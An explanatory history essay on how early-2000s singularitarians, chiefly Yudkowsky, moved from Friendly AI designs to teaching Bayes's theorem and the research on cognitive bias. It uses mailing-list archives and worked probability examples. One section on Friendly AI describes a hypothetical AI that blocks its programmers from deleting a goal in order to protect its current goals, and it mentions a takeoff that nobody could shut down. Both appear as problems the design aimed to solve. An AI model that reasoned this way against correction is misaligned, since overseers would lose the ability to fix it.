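# How early-2000s singularitarians turned from AI design to Bayesian rationality and cognitive bias

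## What were singularitarians discussing around 2000, and what are Bayes's theorem and cognitive bias?

Singularitarians expected smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and wanted to bring it about safely. Their name comes from "the Singularity", a term that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised in the 1980s and 1990s for the point at which something more intelligent than humans arrives and humans can no longer predict the future. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become far more intelligent than people. Around 2000, a small online circle took this idea seriously enough to argue about how to build such machines. Its best-known writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2006 was writing about the mathematics of good reasoning and the psychology of reasoning errors as well as about AI.

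Much of the argument took place on two mailing lists. The Extropians list was a forum for transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry people past the limits of human biology. SL4, which Yudkowsky started, drew many of its members from there and became the main place to discuss safe AI. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2000 to build the AI, employed Yudkowsky as a research fellow and published his longer papers. It later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

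### A goal system that accepts correction

In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that the "small subpaper" he had promised the previous September had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the design document it belonged to. The subpaper's table of contents is mostly about goal systems and how they fail, and several headings already contain the word "Bayesian".

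The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out that June. It used the name Friendly AI for an AI that benefits humans, does not harm them, and stays that way as it improves itself. Yudkowsky meant this to cover AIs far beyond human ability, so he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying stupid or believing something false. To be safe, he also planned for a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from self-improvement to superintelligence in weeks or hours and nobody can shut it down. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely course.

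Yudkowsky believed the future of humanity was at stake. A danger of that size is called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He argued that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of a superhuman AI, with billions of lives at stake, should weigh as much as the certainty of an AI that runs a city's traffic and endangers a few million. He did not endorse the strict arithmetic, but he still held that stakes should count alongside probabilities.

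Most of the text concerns how an AI's goals should fit together. A later summary, the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* page, describes the same scope, which excludes both the architecture of intelligence and the content of the goals. Yudkowsky thought that getting an AI to make a given decision correctly, or to learn what counts as Friendly, resembled problems AI research already faced, but that getting it to *want* to learn was new.

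Yudkowsky proposed a system with Friendliness as its only final goal. The AI would pursue other things, including self-improvement, only so far as it predicted that they would lead to Friendliness. Suppose the programmers want a young AI to spend its time improving itself instead of helping whoever is in the room. They could add self-improvement as a separate final goal with a larger weight, but Yudkowsky called this an incorrect "hack". He wanted them to identify the reason for their wish (a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later) and give the AI that chain of predictions. If one of the predictions turned out to be false, the AI would no longer find the subgoal desirable, and nothing would have to overrule it.

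The final goal itself was harder, and Yudkowsky's approach to it used probability. Suppose an AI has three final goals that it regards as correct by definition, and its programmers try to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will work towards two of the goals if it lets them, and all three if it stops them. By its current goals, it should stop them. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead treat its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, roughly whatever the programmers were trying to describe. He called this "external reference semantics". Such an AI has a reason to accept a correction, because the correction is information about what it was already aiming at. A sentence that a programmer types is evidence about the right goal, much as a camera image is evidence about a room.

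He illustrated the idea with imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its parents and the AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the last conversation, the AI checks first, because it reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm if it has understood correctly, while a mistake could destroy the Midwest.

Yudkowsky himself saw weaknesses in this design. Attaching a number to a goal and calling it a probability does not make the AI treat the goal as a guess. A system whose goals gain or lose strength when certain signals arrive could have the same numbers, and its real goals would probably be the signals. The AI's trust in its programmers is also circular, since it rests partly on their having told the AI that they were reliable. He answered that the AI can test their reliability, but he conceded that an AI with a prior reason to think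 their statements worthless might not respond to any amount of reassurance. Nobody had built a machine of this kind, and he admitted that the probabilities in his worked example had "been pulled out of a hat".

### Five levels and a seed

In a draft that circulated in the spring of 2002, Yudkowsky took up the separate question of how a mind with these goals would think. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, a notice for the Foresight Institute's website, he called the draft the Singularity Institute's "shot at the problem" of a general theory of intelligence.

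In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided a mind into five levels, each resting on the one beneath it: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation. He blamed much of AI's poor record on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence, and on programs that manipulate words with nothing underneath to give them meaning. For comparison, he imagined a research team that tries to build an arithmetic program without knowing how addition works, so it stores every sum separately. For 32-bit numbers, the table would need eighteen billion billion entries.

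The last part of the paper is about seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and to keep improving by doing so. He contrasted it with human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated faster and faster while the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. A seed AI's improvements would also make it better at improving itself. He expected this process to yield little until the AI already had some general intelligence, and he expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages. Beyond some point that nobody could identify, the AI might continue without them. He saw no reason for it to stop near the human level, since humans are only the first species intelligent enough to wonder about such limits.

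Members of SL4 had the draft by 8 April, about two weeks before Yudkowsky (2002) announced it to the Extropians list in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Some of the discussion was technical. In *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Houston (2002) responded to a passage on how badly programming languages handle parallel computation with what he had seen in computational pharmacology. Yudkowsky wrote that one could test the theory against psychology and neuroscience or try to build a mind with it, and that he meant to build as soon as the institute found the money.

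In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a memoir from 2007 or later, he wrote that in the paper he had been describing the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence while believing that he was describing AI. He was writing in hindsight, and in the same passage he admits that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years. But the 2002 text partly supports his account. It draws heavily on the work of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and its explanation of concepts starts with what happens in a reader's head when the reader tries to picture a triangular light bulb.

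### Probability and psychology before the turn

Both of Yudkowsky's later subjects were already present in the design texts. Probability was part of the AI's specification. Yudkowsky introduced Bayes's theorem in 2001 to define how a programmer's statement should change an AI's beliefs. He also used it to do what pain and disappointment do in humans. An AI that acts and fails loses confidence that the action works, and after a few failures the action is no longer worth taking. In 2002 he described the AI's choices in terms of expected utility, which means valuing an action by the worth of each possible result multiplied by its probability. He still allowed that a mind might regard its present morals as a "probabilistic approximation" to the right ones.

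The 2001 text contains a cancer-test problem that most people, including doctors, get badly wrong, and which later became one of his standard teaching examples. At this stage he added a footnote asking readers not to see these mistakes as stupidity, since our ancestors had little use for explicit statistics, and moved on. He remarked that people do not reason by the theorem, "but an AI would".

Discussions of human error mostly served to contrast people with AI. Yudkowsky imagined four rivals for tribal chief and argued that the one who honestly overrated himself would gather the most support, because he could make grand promises without telling a lie that others might detect. Evolution would therefore favour sincere, self-serving mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that designers should not expect the same vanity in an AI, which, without that evolutionary history, would be as likely to slant its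 beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself.

There are hints of the later concern with bias. He warned designers that people rationalise ugly designs, and he thought it proper for an AI to mark a programmer's correction as probably the product of an evolved bias. In 2002 he attributed AI's past failures partly to "psychological sources of error" among researchers, and his bibliography that year lists the 1974 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on heuristics and biases. But he was mainly concerned with errors made by people building AI, and he wanted them to avoid those errors so that they would build it correctly. The turn that followed shifted the emphasis to the reader's own judgment.

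### Bayes's theorem

Probability in this tradition means degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone is in a claim, given what that person knows. Two people with different information can therefore reasonably give different numbers. Others define probability as the frequency of an event in a long run of similar cases. That definition works well for dice and medical tests, but it helps less with the question of whether the first self-improving AI will be safe, because there is no run of similar cases to count.

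Bayes's theorem is the rule for changing a degree of belief when evidence arrives. In its ordinary form:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

- H is the hypothesis, the claim in question.
- E is the evidence.
- P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before taking E into account.
- P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing E if H is true. The upright bar means "given".
- P(E) is the probability of seeing E at all, whether H is true or false.
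- P(H|E) is the posterior, the probability of H after taking E into account.

The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H|E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E|H) × P(H). Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes's theorem. In Yudkowsky's 2001 version, one imagines many possible worlds, crosses out those that do not fit the observation, and checks in what share of the remaining worlds H is true.

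The odds form comes from writing the theorem once for H and once for not-H, then dividing. P(E) cancels:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E|H) / P(E|not-H))

- P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) is the posterior odds.
- P(H) / P(not-H) is the prior odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.
- P(E|H) / P(E|not-H) is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

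This form makes it easy to see what gives evidence its strength. In one of the 2001 examples, an AI is 90% confident that an action is Friendly, and a programmer then types that it is not. By the AI's estimates, this message is 9,000 times more probable if the action is unFriendly, so the odds that it is unFriendly go from 1:9 to 1,000:1. The warning is strong evidence, even if the AI did not expect it, because the AI would so rarely receive one about a harmless action.

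Anyone using Bayes's theorem has to supply the prior and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Two people who disagree about either can both apply the theorem correctly and reach different answers.

### Heuristics and biases

"Heuristic" had two meanings for this audience. In AI it meant a rule of thumb inside a program. In 2002 Yudkowsky spoke well of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that used heuristics to rewrite its own heuristics. In psychology a heuristic is a mental shortcut that often works, in which a person replaces a hard question about probability or quantity with an easier one. For example, someone might judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

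A bias is an error that repeatedly goes in the same direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but a bias remains. A strong opinion is not a bias in this sense, since someone with a lopsided prior may be reasoning from it correctly. Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2001, when he called an AI's lopsided starting belief an "a priori differential" and rejected the word "bias" for it.

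The heuristics-and-biases programme is the research tradition that Tversky and Kahneman began in the early 1970s. They used people's errors in judgment to infer the mental shortcuts behind them. In their 1974 article, they compared these shortcuts to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, but in haze it makes things seem too far away, and that mistake reveals a rule people also use in clear weather. Tversky and Kahneman therefore wrote questions for which a suspected shortcut would give a wrong answer, and recorded which answer people gave.

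This method needs a correct answer, which probability theory can provide even when nobody knows the facts. An experimenter can't check someone's estimate that there is a 20% chance of war in the next ten years, but can check whether that person's estimates are consistent with each other. "A war and a recession" cannot be more probable than "a war", because every future that contains both contains a war. If people rate the combination as more probable, the experimenter has found an error without knowing what will happen. When a question states all the relevant numbers, as the cancer-test problem does, Bayes's theorem gives a single correct answer. All of this assumes that participants took the question to be about mathematical probability.

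## When did the emphasis shift to rationality, and why before the blogs existed?

Yudkowsky began teaching Bayes's theorem to other list members in 2002, more than four years before he had a blog. He began explaining the psychology of bias a little later, and in June 2006 he first told readers to study it before the case for AI risk. The lists kept dated archives, so readers can check this sequence against his 2008 recollections.

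### A puzzle about two children

In May 2001 Lee Corbin, a regular on the Extropians list, posted some probability puzzles to it. One of them, as Corbin repeated it on 12 May in *Re: Fun with Bayes' Theorem*, concerns a man who has a little girl and whose wife is pregnant again. He tells a mathematician that he has two children and that one of them is a girl, and asks how likely it is that the other is a boy. Corbin's answer was 2/3. Boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl are equally likely birth orders. The man's statement rules out boy-boy, and two of the remaining three include a boy.

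Yudkowsky (2001), in *I strongly disagree with Lee's answer*, had objected the day before that the puzzle left out how the speaker had decided what to say, which he needed to know to work out the probability. His example was a game show, "ExtroQuiz", with a prize behind one of three doors. You pick door C, and the host opens door A to show that it is empty. In the usual version of this puzzle, you should switch to B. But this host knows that most Extropians have heard the puzzle and will switch, so he opens a door only when switching would lose. The chance that the prize is behind B is therefore zero, although you have seen the same thing you would see in the usual version.

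On 13 May Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the children. He wrote that the answer depends on how many parents *do* say that they have a girl, whereas Corbin had counted how many *could*. Parents of two girls will always mention a girl, but if parents of a boy and a girl choose at random which child to mention, only half will mention the girl. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the prior odds of a mixed pair against two girls are 2:1 and the likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the posterior odds are 1:1 and the chance of a boy is 1/2.

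Corbin found it more convenient to do without hypotheses about what the speaker might have said. He replied that calling 2/3 the wrong answer begged the question. He had a point, because the puzzle doesn't specify that parents choose at random. Yudkowsky's original complaint, that the puzzle gave too little information, was easier to defend than his later insistence on 1/2. By then he had moved to a much broader claim, writing late on 13 May that Bayesian probabilities "automatically govern" every problem posed in ordinary language about the real world.

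Corbin also mentioned that he had always felt left out of the controversy between Bayesians and non-Bayesians. "There are non-Bayesians?" Yudkowsky answered on 15 May. He said he had never heard of any, and that where he came from, "Bayesian reasoning" was practically another name for "normative rationality", meaning the way people ought to reason. Corbin found him a passage that described the two sides as armed camps, divided for more than sixty years, and Yudkowsky had replied to it by 19 May.

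### From puzzles to lessons

Yudkowsky had cited Tversky and Kahneman by the spring of 2002, and had included the cancer-test problem in his AI design a year before that. He started writing posts to teach these ideas to people in the late summer of 2002.

Yudkowsky had described seeing Bayes's theorem flow beneath all cognition like blood beneath skin. On SL4 that August, a member called Christian L. said he could not see why anyone would write poetry about it. He reported a warning, printed directly under the theorem in a probability textbook, that no theorem had been so much misused by so many. He doubted that Yudkowsky even understood it and set him an exercise. In a certain country, 10% of the people are Xs and the rest are Ys, and 80% of Xs but only 1% of Ys are tall. If a tourist meets someone tall, how likely is that person to be an X?

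In *Re: Bayesian Pop Quiz*, dated 29 August 2002, Yudkowsky solved the problem by counting people. Out of a thousand, 80 are tall Xs and 9 are tall Ys, so a tall person has an 80/89 chance of being an X. He then pasted in part of a "work in progress" that he thought he might never finish. It describes a cancer that 1% of people have and a test that misses 2% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer. Yudkowsky wanted to help students who could get this number from the formula but still found it bizarre. In 2001 he had excused people's failure at such problems in a footnote to his description of the AI, but by August 2002 he was trying to teach people how to solve them.

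The draft looks like a forerunner of *An intuitive explanation of Bayes' theorem* (Yudkowsky 2003), which he put on his website the next year.

In October 2002 Corbin posted two quotations to the list from an early book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that probability theory is an extension of logic. Corbin was still struggling to understand the division between Bayesians and non-Bayesians. Seventeen months earlier, Yudkowsky had been surprised to learn that anyone disagreed with him. He now denied that anyone really could. "There are no non-Bayesians," he told Corbin on 15 October, only people who understood how they were using Bayes' theorem and people who didn't.

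During 2003 the problems became a pastime. In March, list members worked on one about blue eggs with pearls in them. Lee Daniel Crocker got the right answer, 5/8, and said he hadn't done "anything Bayesian". He had divided the share of eggs that were blue and held pearls (25%) by the share that were blue (40%), and Yudkowsky pointed out that this step was a form of Bayes's theorem. On 5 July, Corbin (2003) asked in *More Hard Problems Using Bayes' Theorem, Please* for problems tougher than those in his textbooks, and recalled that "great problems" had come from the list before. By September, Yudkowsky and Hal Finney were discussing, in a thread called "Today's evil Bayesian math problem", how to prove a result about drawing red and white chips from a pot.

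The July thread also shows Yudkowsky explaining the heuristics-and-biases field to someone else. Corbin had been reading a paper on how people handle these problems, and he thought its phrase "non-Bayesian algorithms" took a side in the statisticians' dispute over what probability means. On 9 July Yudkowsky told him that in this branch of psychology "non-Bayesian" simply meant a wrong answer, and that the experimenters had given credit for the right one however people reached it. He was less sure about the disagreements within the field. He placed the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in Tversky and Kahneman's camp and could not recall him taking part in the dispute over probability. Gigerenzer was the programme's best-known critic, and one of his objections was that a frequentist need not accept that there is a right answer about the probability of a single event.

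Discussion of the subject continued on extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list. In January 2005 a member who signed as Amara, in *A New Year's gift for Bayesians*, passed on a warning from a textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. They wrote that in models with several unknown quantities, no single prior can serve as the neutral starting point for every question. This gave reason for concern to anyone who hoped that Bayes' theorem would settle arguments by itself.

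On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) announced in *Two draft papers* that he had written two chapters for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book on global catastrophic risks. He sent the message to SL4 and seven other addresses, most of them lists for transhumanists or AI researchers. One chapter introduced the experimental psychology of human error, focusing on catastrophes, and the other made the case about AI. He recommended that people who planned to read both start with the one on error. The AI chapter was now the standard introduction to Friendly AI, and he asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead.

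### What he remembered in 2008

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, described the shift as a series of steps. He encountered the puzzle about two children and realized he was a Bayesian, then came across the research on bias. He read Jaynes, saw how far his own work fell short, and threw away his old designs. He warned that although he could usually remember why things in his life had happened, he often could not remember the order or even the year. His account may well be neater than what happened, so the dated posts are a useful check on it.

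The archived messages support the opening scene quite closely. In the memoir, a mathematician says that she has two children and at least one is a boy. Yudkowsky gets 1/2, someone tells him that this is "the Bayesian answer", and he asks how there can be any such thing as non-Bayesian statistics. In the 2001 thread, a father with a girl asks the mathematician instead, but the argument and the astonishment are the same. The remembered scene is unlikely to have happened earlier, since Yudkowsky said in May 2001 that he had never heard of a non-Bayesian. In 2008 he was unsure whether he had known at the time that the rule was called Bayes's, but he had, because the table of contents he posted in April 2001 already used the name.

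Yudkowsky's memoir draws a sharper contrast between his earlier and later views of probability theory than his posts do. He writes that his earlier self thought of it as a useful tool and had no idea that it might be a law, but in May 2001 he was already telling Corbin that Bayesian probabilities governed all real-world problems. The two can be reconciled because he was talking to Corbin about how to answer a question, and in the design documents of the same year Bayes' theorem is one component among many. He had not yet concluded that it constrained the whole design.

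His introduction to the bias research is harder to date. He remembered finding a web page, converted from a PowerPoint introduction to behavioural economics, that mentioned some results without references. The results startled him so much that he wrote to ask the author whether the experiments were real, and the author sent him a scan of what he calls Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper. The 2002 bibliography lists their 1974 article, so he may have had the year wrong or read both. He knew of the work by 2002, but no dated post records the scan.

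He then did very little about it, as he admits with some embarrassment. The standard collection, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, was not online, and he had decided to get along without books that weren't. Emil Gilliam, a reader of the lists, was annoyed enough by this to buy him a copy. Gilliam later confirmed the story and said he was annoyed in 2002 or 2003, when Yudkowsky liked to joke that everything worth reading was on the internet. Gilliam was also recalling this in 2008, but he is a second source, and his account is consistent with the July 2003 post in which Yudkowsky explains the field to Corbin.

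The archive includes discussion of Jaynes by October 2002. In July 2003 Yudkowsky was recommending Jaynes's online lectures as more accessible than his book, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. In 2008 Yudkowsky credited the book, though he could not say whether he had read it before or after he realised how serious his earlier mistakes about AI had been.

The decision to discard the old designs is the step with the least evidence. Yudkowsky writes that he "called a full stop" and afterwards meant to accept only design choices he understood well enough to see that nothing else would work. No dated post announces this. On 10 May 2003 he was still answering a critique of the 2001 documents, and the public retirement of *Creating Friendly AI* came three years later. He might have given up on the designs in private long before he told people to change their links. His later statements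 about when the change happened do not agree. In January 2010 he said that the end of 2004 was fairly close to the beginning of his Bayesian enlightenment, more than two years after the pop quiz. But on his home page he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

The shift was most likely gradual. Yudkowsky taught Bayes' theorem from 2002, learned the psychology of cognitive bias over the next year or so, and gave up his AI designs somewhere between 2003 and 2006. If so, he was teaching people to reason like Bayesians before he had finished working out what Bayesianism meant for AI.

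### Building an AI, and finding people who would listen

In the memoir, Yudkowsky says AI was the reason for all of this. He recalls asking other would-be builders how they would make an AI friendly. They often invented a scheme on the spot, and no two schemes agreed. When they said they couldn't see why a plan would fail, he took this to show only their ignorance. Then he realized that his own plans had no better support. Jaynes would show that several legitimate ways of doing a calculation gave the same answer, and would trace a rival's different answer to an illegitimate step. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of Friendly AI that he could defend in the same way, so he took up probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend them to a mind that can reason about and change itself.

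This accounts well for the interest in probability, which was part of the AI's specification from the start. But other people building AI knew the same mathematics and did not turn to the study of rationality. Ben Goertzel, who was developing the Novamente system, joined the pop-quiz thread on 30 August 2002. He explained that Novamente used probabilistic inference as one of a family of processes that all revised the same pool of knowledge. He accepted Yudkowsky's point that one could in principle describe every member of the family in probabilistic terms, but did not find this "all that useful". The difference seems to be that Goertzel thought a builder could try methods out and keep the ones that worked, while Yudkowsky thought a mistake might be fatal and wanted to know in advance whether a method would work.

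The needs of AI design do less to explain the interest in the psychology of bias. By Yudkowsky's argument in 2001, an AI would not inherit human vanity, so its designers would not need to put human biases into it or take them out. Human bias still matters to the design because the designers are human. Yudkowsky remembered it in roughly this way, saying that the experiments made him see that his "Traditional Rationality", the sort of advice on honest thinking he had taken from the physicist Richard Feynman, was not strict enough. This is a good reason for an AI researcher to study bias, but a weaker reason to write an introduction to it for the general public.

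Yudkowsky gave a different reason in 2011, when the mathematician John Baez interviewed him. Baez had thought that Yudkowsky's main concern was AI, but then found him running a blog that seemed to be for people who wanted to be more rational. Yudkowsky said that his goals had not changed, but that after a few years of failing to get other people involved, he had concluded that he must go back and explain the basics first. Donors would always prefer a charity for sick kittens, he said, unless they knew about things like scope neglect (caring little more about a problem when it becomes many times larger). He also said that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started explaining the basics.

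That fits June 2006 very well, when Yudkowsky was asking people to read about bias before they read about AI. It does not fit 2002 and 2003. The problems about eggs and poker chips did not lead up to an argument about AI, and the people solving them were Extropians, most of whom needed no persuading that technology might transform the world. The trouble Yudkowsky had with his audience in 2002 was that someone on SL4, a list for people who already took the Singularity seriously, could not see why he made such a fuss about a theorem.

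The explanation also comes from someone whose plan had worked. By 2011 the blogs had readers and the institute had more money, so it was easy to describe the whole change as strategy. But Yudkowsky still spoke of teaching as preparation for a permanent return to the decision theory of self-modifying AI. He meant to write a book on rationality and study mathematics for at least a year first.

### Extropian habits and old books

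The Extropians were already praising rationality before SL4 existed. The philosopher Max More, one of the movement's founders, listed rational thinking among its principles. He also promoted "pancritical rationalism", the view that people should hold every belief open to criticism, including their belief in criticism. The economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian, proposed "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed scientific claims. A price of thirty cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if a claim proves true implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone who had spent a few years among Extropians would have found it natural to put a number on a belief about the future.

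The archive also shows that Corbin influenced Yudkowsky more directly. Corbin posted the puzzles in May 2001, brought in the Jaynes quotations in October 2002, and asked for harder problems in July 2003, in a thread where he said he had wanted to join the Bayesian controversy since 1972. Yudkowsky became the teacher, but several of his best-known remarks on the subject are replies to Corbin. Without Corbin's questions, he might have treated Bayes' theorem only as part of AI design.

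Yudkowsky went on to teach something somewhat different from what the Extropians had passed on. Their pancritical rationalism comes from the school of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a theory but never make it probable. In August 2002 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that a small but growing movement wanted to replace Popper's view with a Bayesian one, and he plainly belonged to it. The older habits help explain why people on the list welcomed his lessons, but they had been there for a decade, so they can't explain why the lessons began when they did.

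New publications and Kahneman's Nobel prize don't seem to explain the timing. Yudkowsky posted his draft lesson on the cancer test in August 2002, six weeks before Kahneman won the prize in economics. A large new collection of research on heuristics and biases also came out in 2002, and Cambridge University Press published Jaynes's book in 2003. But the works that Yudkowsky thanked in his memoir were mostly old: a paper from the early 1970s, a collection from 1982, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, which he credited with sparing him a great deal of wasted time on ad hoc systems.

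Even Jaynes's book was not really new. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004), a review of the printed book, notes that a nearly complete manuscript had gone online before Jaynes died in 1998 and had "achieved cult status" there. In July 2003 Corbin was still planning to order the printed version. A free manuscript mattered more than a publication date to a man who read only what he could find on the internet, and the same habit kept him from reading the 1982 collection until Gilliam paid for it. Access mattered, but it depended more on websites and a friend's generosity than on what publishers released in 2002 and 2003.

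The new collection may have made more difference later. In *Hazardous Heuristics*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) reviews it and picks out its work on emotion, on biases outside the laboratory, and on what they imply for policy and the regulation of risk. Those subjects are close to those of a chapter on how people judge catastrophes. When Yudkowsky told Baez what an audience ought to know, he named scope neglect and the "affect heuristic", people's tendency to judge a thing by how it makes them feel.

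### A test of who belonged

Shared standards can unite a small group, but they can also rank its members, and the puzzles did some of this from the beginning. In his post of 15 May 2001, Yudkowsky ranked the possible answers. At the bottom was the "naive human", who says 1/2 without thinking. Next came the "naive mathematician", who says 1/3, and then the Bayesian, who says that you would expect 1/3 but it is really 1/2. At the top was someone who also predicts that nearly every mathematician will get it wrong. Yudkowsky was partly joking, but he did say that a person higher up was showing deeper knowledge, and two days earlier he had discussed who would be entitled to gloat.

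Yudkowsky made the joke about membership explicit in his 2003 introduction to Bayes's theorem. "Soon you will be one of us," he promised the reader, just before explaining how gentle the lesson would be. The line is friendly, and the essay is an attempt to let people in, but he still treated the theorem as something that divides insiders from everyone else, as he had in his remark to Corbin about those who understand and those who don't.

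By 2006 Yudkowsky was using the bias literature in this way too, and less politely. He posted a section of the bias chapter to SL4 that year, and Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher on the list, attacked it. Loosemore reprinted the exchange on 26 August in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006). Yudkowsky declared that Loosemore had never heard of the field he was criticising. His advice was still "RTFM!", programmers' rude shorthand for "read the manual", by which he meant *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. By Gilliam's dating, Yudkowsky himself had been working without that book three or four years earlier.

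Outsiders noticed an air of superiority but traced it to different sources. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted governments to regulate AI, debated the Singularity Institute in 2003. His *SIAI critique* criticized the institute's contempt for the democratic process, which he thought rested on contempt for the general public. The attitude reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. His complaint was about politics and would apply to any group of experts, so it is only indirect evidence that Bayes's theorem or the bias research served as a badge of superiority.

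The SL4 wiki had a page for people who hoped to help the institute build the AI, "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". In a 2009 call for visiting fellows, the institute admitted that more than one brilliant person had failed to get in touch for fear of not being good enough. A reader replied that they could hardly be blamed, since one of Yudkowsky's documents had seemed to say that "only the cool kids" could play.

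Most of this evidence is from 2006 or later, after the turn was well under way, so it better explains why the new standards lasted than why Yudkowsky adopted them. In 2001 he was enjoying an argument that he expected to win, on a list where people admired that, and this probably encouraged him to keep going. He was interested in the mathematics regardless. The timing makes most sense if he came to the theorem through AI, found a reason to explain it in his exchanges with Corbin and the list, and later put the explanation first because it was difficult to recruit people for AI work.

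### From the lists to the blogs

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. The first entry for that year in the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* is "The Martial Art of Rationality", in which Yudkowsky presents clear thinking as a skill that people can train. He argues that it is harder to develop than skill at fighting, partly because it is harder to check whether you have it. He says that recent science has supplied the theory for such training and that the remaining task is to communicate it. He names research on biases, Bayesian probability, evolutionary psychology and social psychology. All four had been in his writing by 2002, when he used them to help people understand or build an AI.

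For a long stretch Yudkowsky wrote roughly one blog post a day. The blog suited teaching a sequence of lessons better than a mailing list did. A good explanation on SL4 was buried in the archive within a week, and he had to repeat it for the next person who asked. On the blog he could link back to it, and each post could assume the earlier ones. He relies on earlier posts this way in his 2008 memoir, where he twice skips part of his story because he has "already spoken" of it.

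The arguments moved into the comments under each post but changed little. When the memoir appeared on Overcoming Bias, readers resumed arguing about the puzzle of the two children. One asked why anybody should assume that parents choose at random which child to mention, a complaint close to Corbin's in 2001. Another called the opening chapters of Jaynes's book awful and full of technical mistakes. A third had presented a method that morning for predicting what newly sequenced genes do, and pointed out that it relied on an approximation because the exact Bayesian calculation was too difficult. This reader said that an answer you can compute is better than an optimal one that you can't. Gilliam also commented, to correct the record about the book.

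LessWrong followed in 2009. Readers could now write their own posts and vote on each other's, so the site took over from the lists as a place where anyone could start a discussion. RationalWiki's *LessWrong* article, written by critics of the site, describes it as a community blog that aims to refine "the art of human rationality", with many members who share Yudkowsky's interest in transhumanism, AI and the Singularity. Newcomers would now encounter these old subjects through a site about thinking well.

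The mailing lists continued for a while in a smaller role. SL4 members had been the first to see Yudkowsky's new paper in 2002, but on 1 December 2009 a member forwarded them an appeal that was already on LessWrong, Salamon (2009), *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*. Fifteen "Less Wrongers" had spent the summer in a house in Santa Clara, working for the institute on projects to reduce existential risk, and there was now room for more. Anna Salamon wrote that working with this group had "felt like I was learning to think".

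## Why treat probability theory as a law for minds, including artificial ones?

The lessons on the blogs rested on the claim that probability theory is a law for minds, which most users of Bayes's theorem never need to assume. A doctor interpreting a cancer test can treat the theorem as a tool, useful when a problem comes with the right numbers. Yudkowsky wrote in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that he had once seen the theorem as a tool too, and that Jaynes changed his mind by presenting probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox".

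The difference is a bit like the one between a tape measure and geometry. A surveyor can pace out distances instead of using a tape measure. But if her figures make the straight line from A to C nine miles and the route through B seven, she has made a mistake, whatever method she used. Treating probability as a law means holding degrees of belief to the same standard. A person or a machine may arrive at them in any way, but if they break the rules of probability, there is a mistake in them.

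### Two children, two answers

The two-children puzzle, which Yudkowsky and Corbin argued over in 2001, shows how much the rules of probability can require. In the 2008 version, a mathematician has two children, at least one of whom is a boy. The question is how likely it is that both are boys, if each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl regardless of the other's sex.

You might have learned about the boy by asking, "Is at least one a boy?" and getting a truthful yes. Or she might have volunteered the information, and a parent with one of each would have been equally likely to mention the girl.

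| Family | Prior | Chance of "yes" if you ask | Prior × chance | Chance of volunteering "a boy" | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boys | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two girls | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 3/4 | | 1/2 |

If you asked, the probability of two boys is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. If she volunteered it, the probability is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2. The answers differ because you learned the same fact about her family in different ways.

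More generally, let q be the chance that a parent with one of each would mention the boy. Then:

P(two boys | she mentions a boy) = (1/4) / (1/4 + q/2) = 1 / (1 + 2q)

The answer is 1/3 if q = 1 and 1/2 if q = 1/2. If parents always mention a daughter when they have one, then q = 0 and both children are certainly boys.

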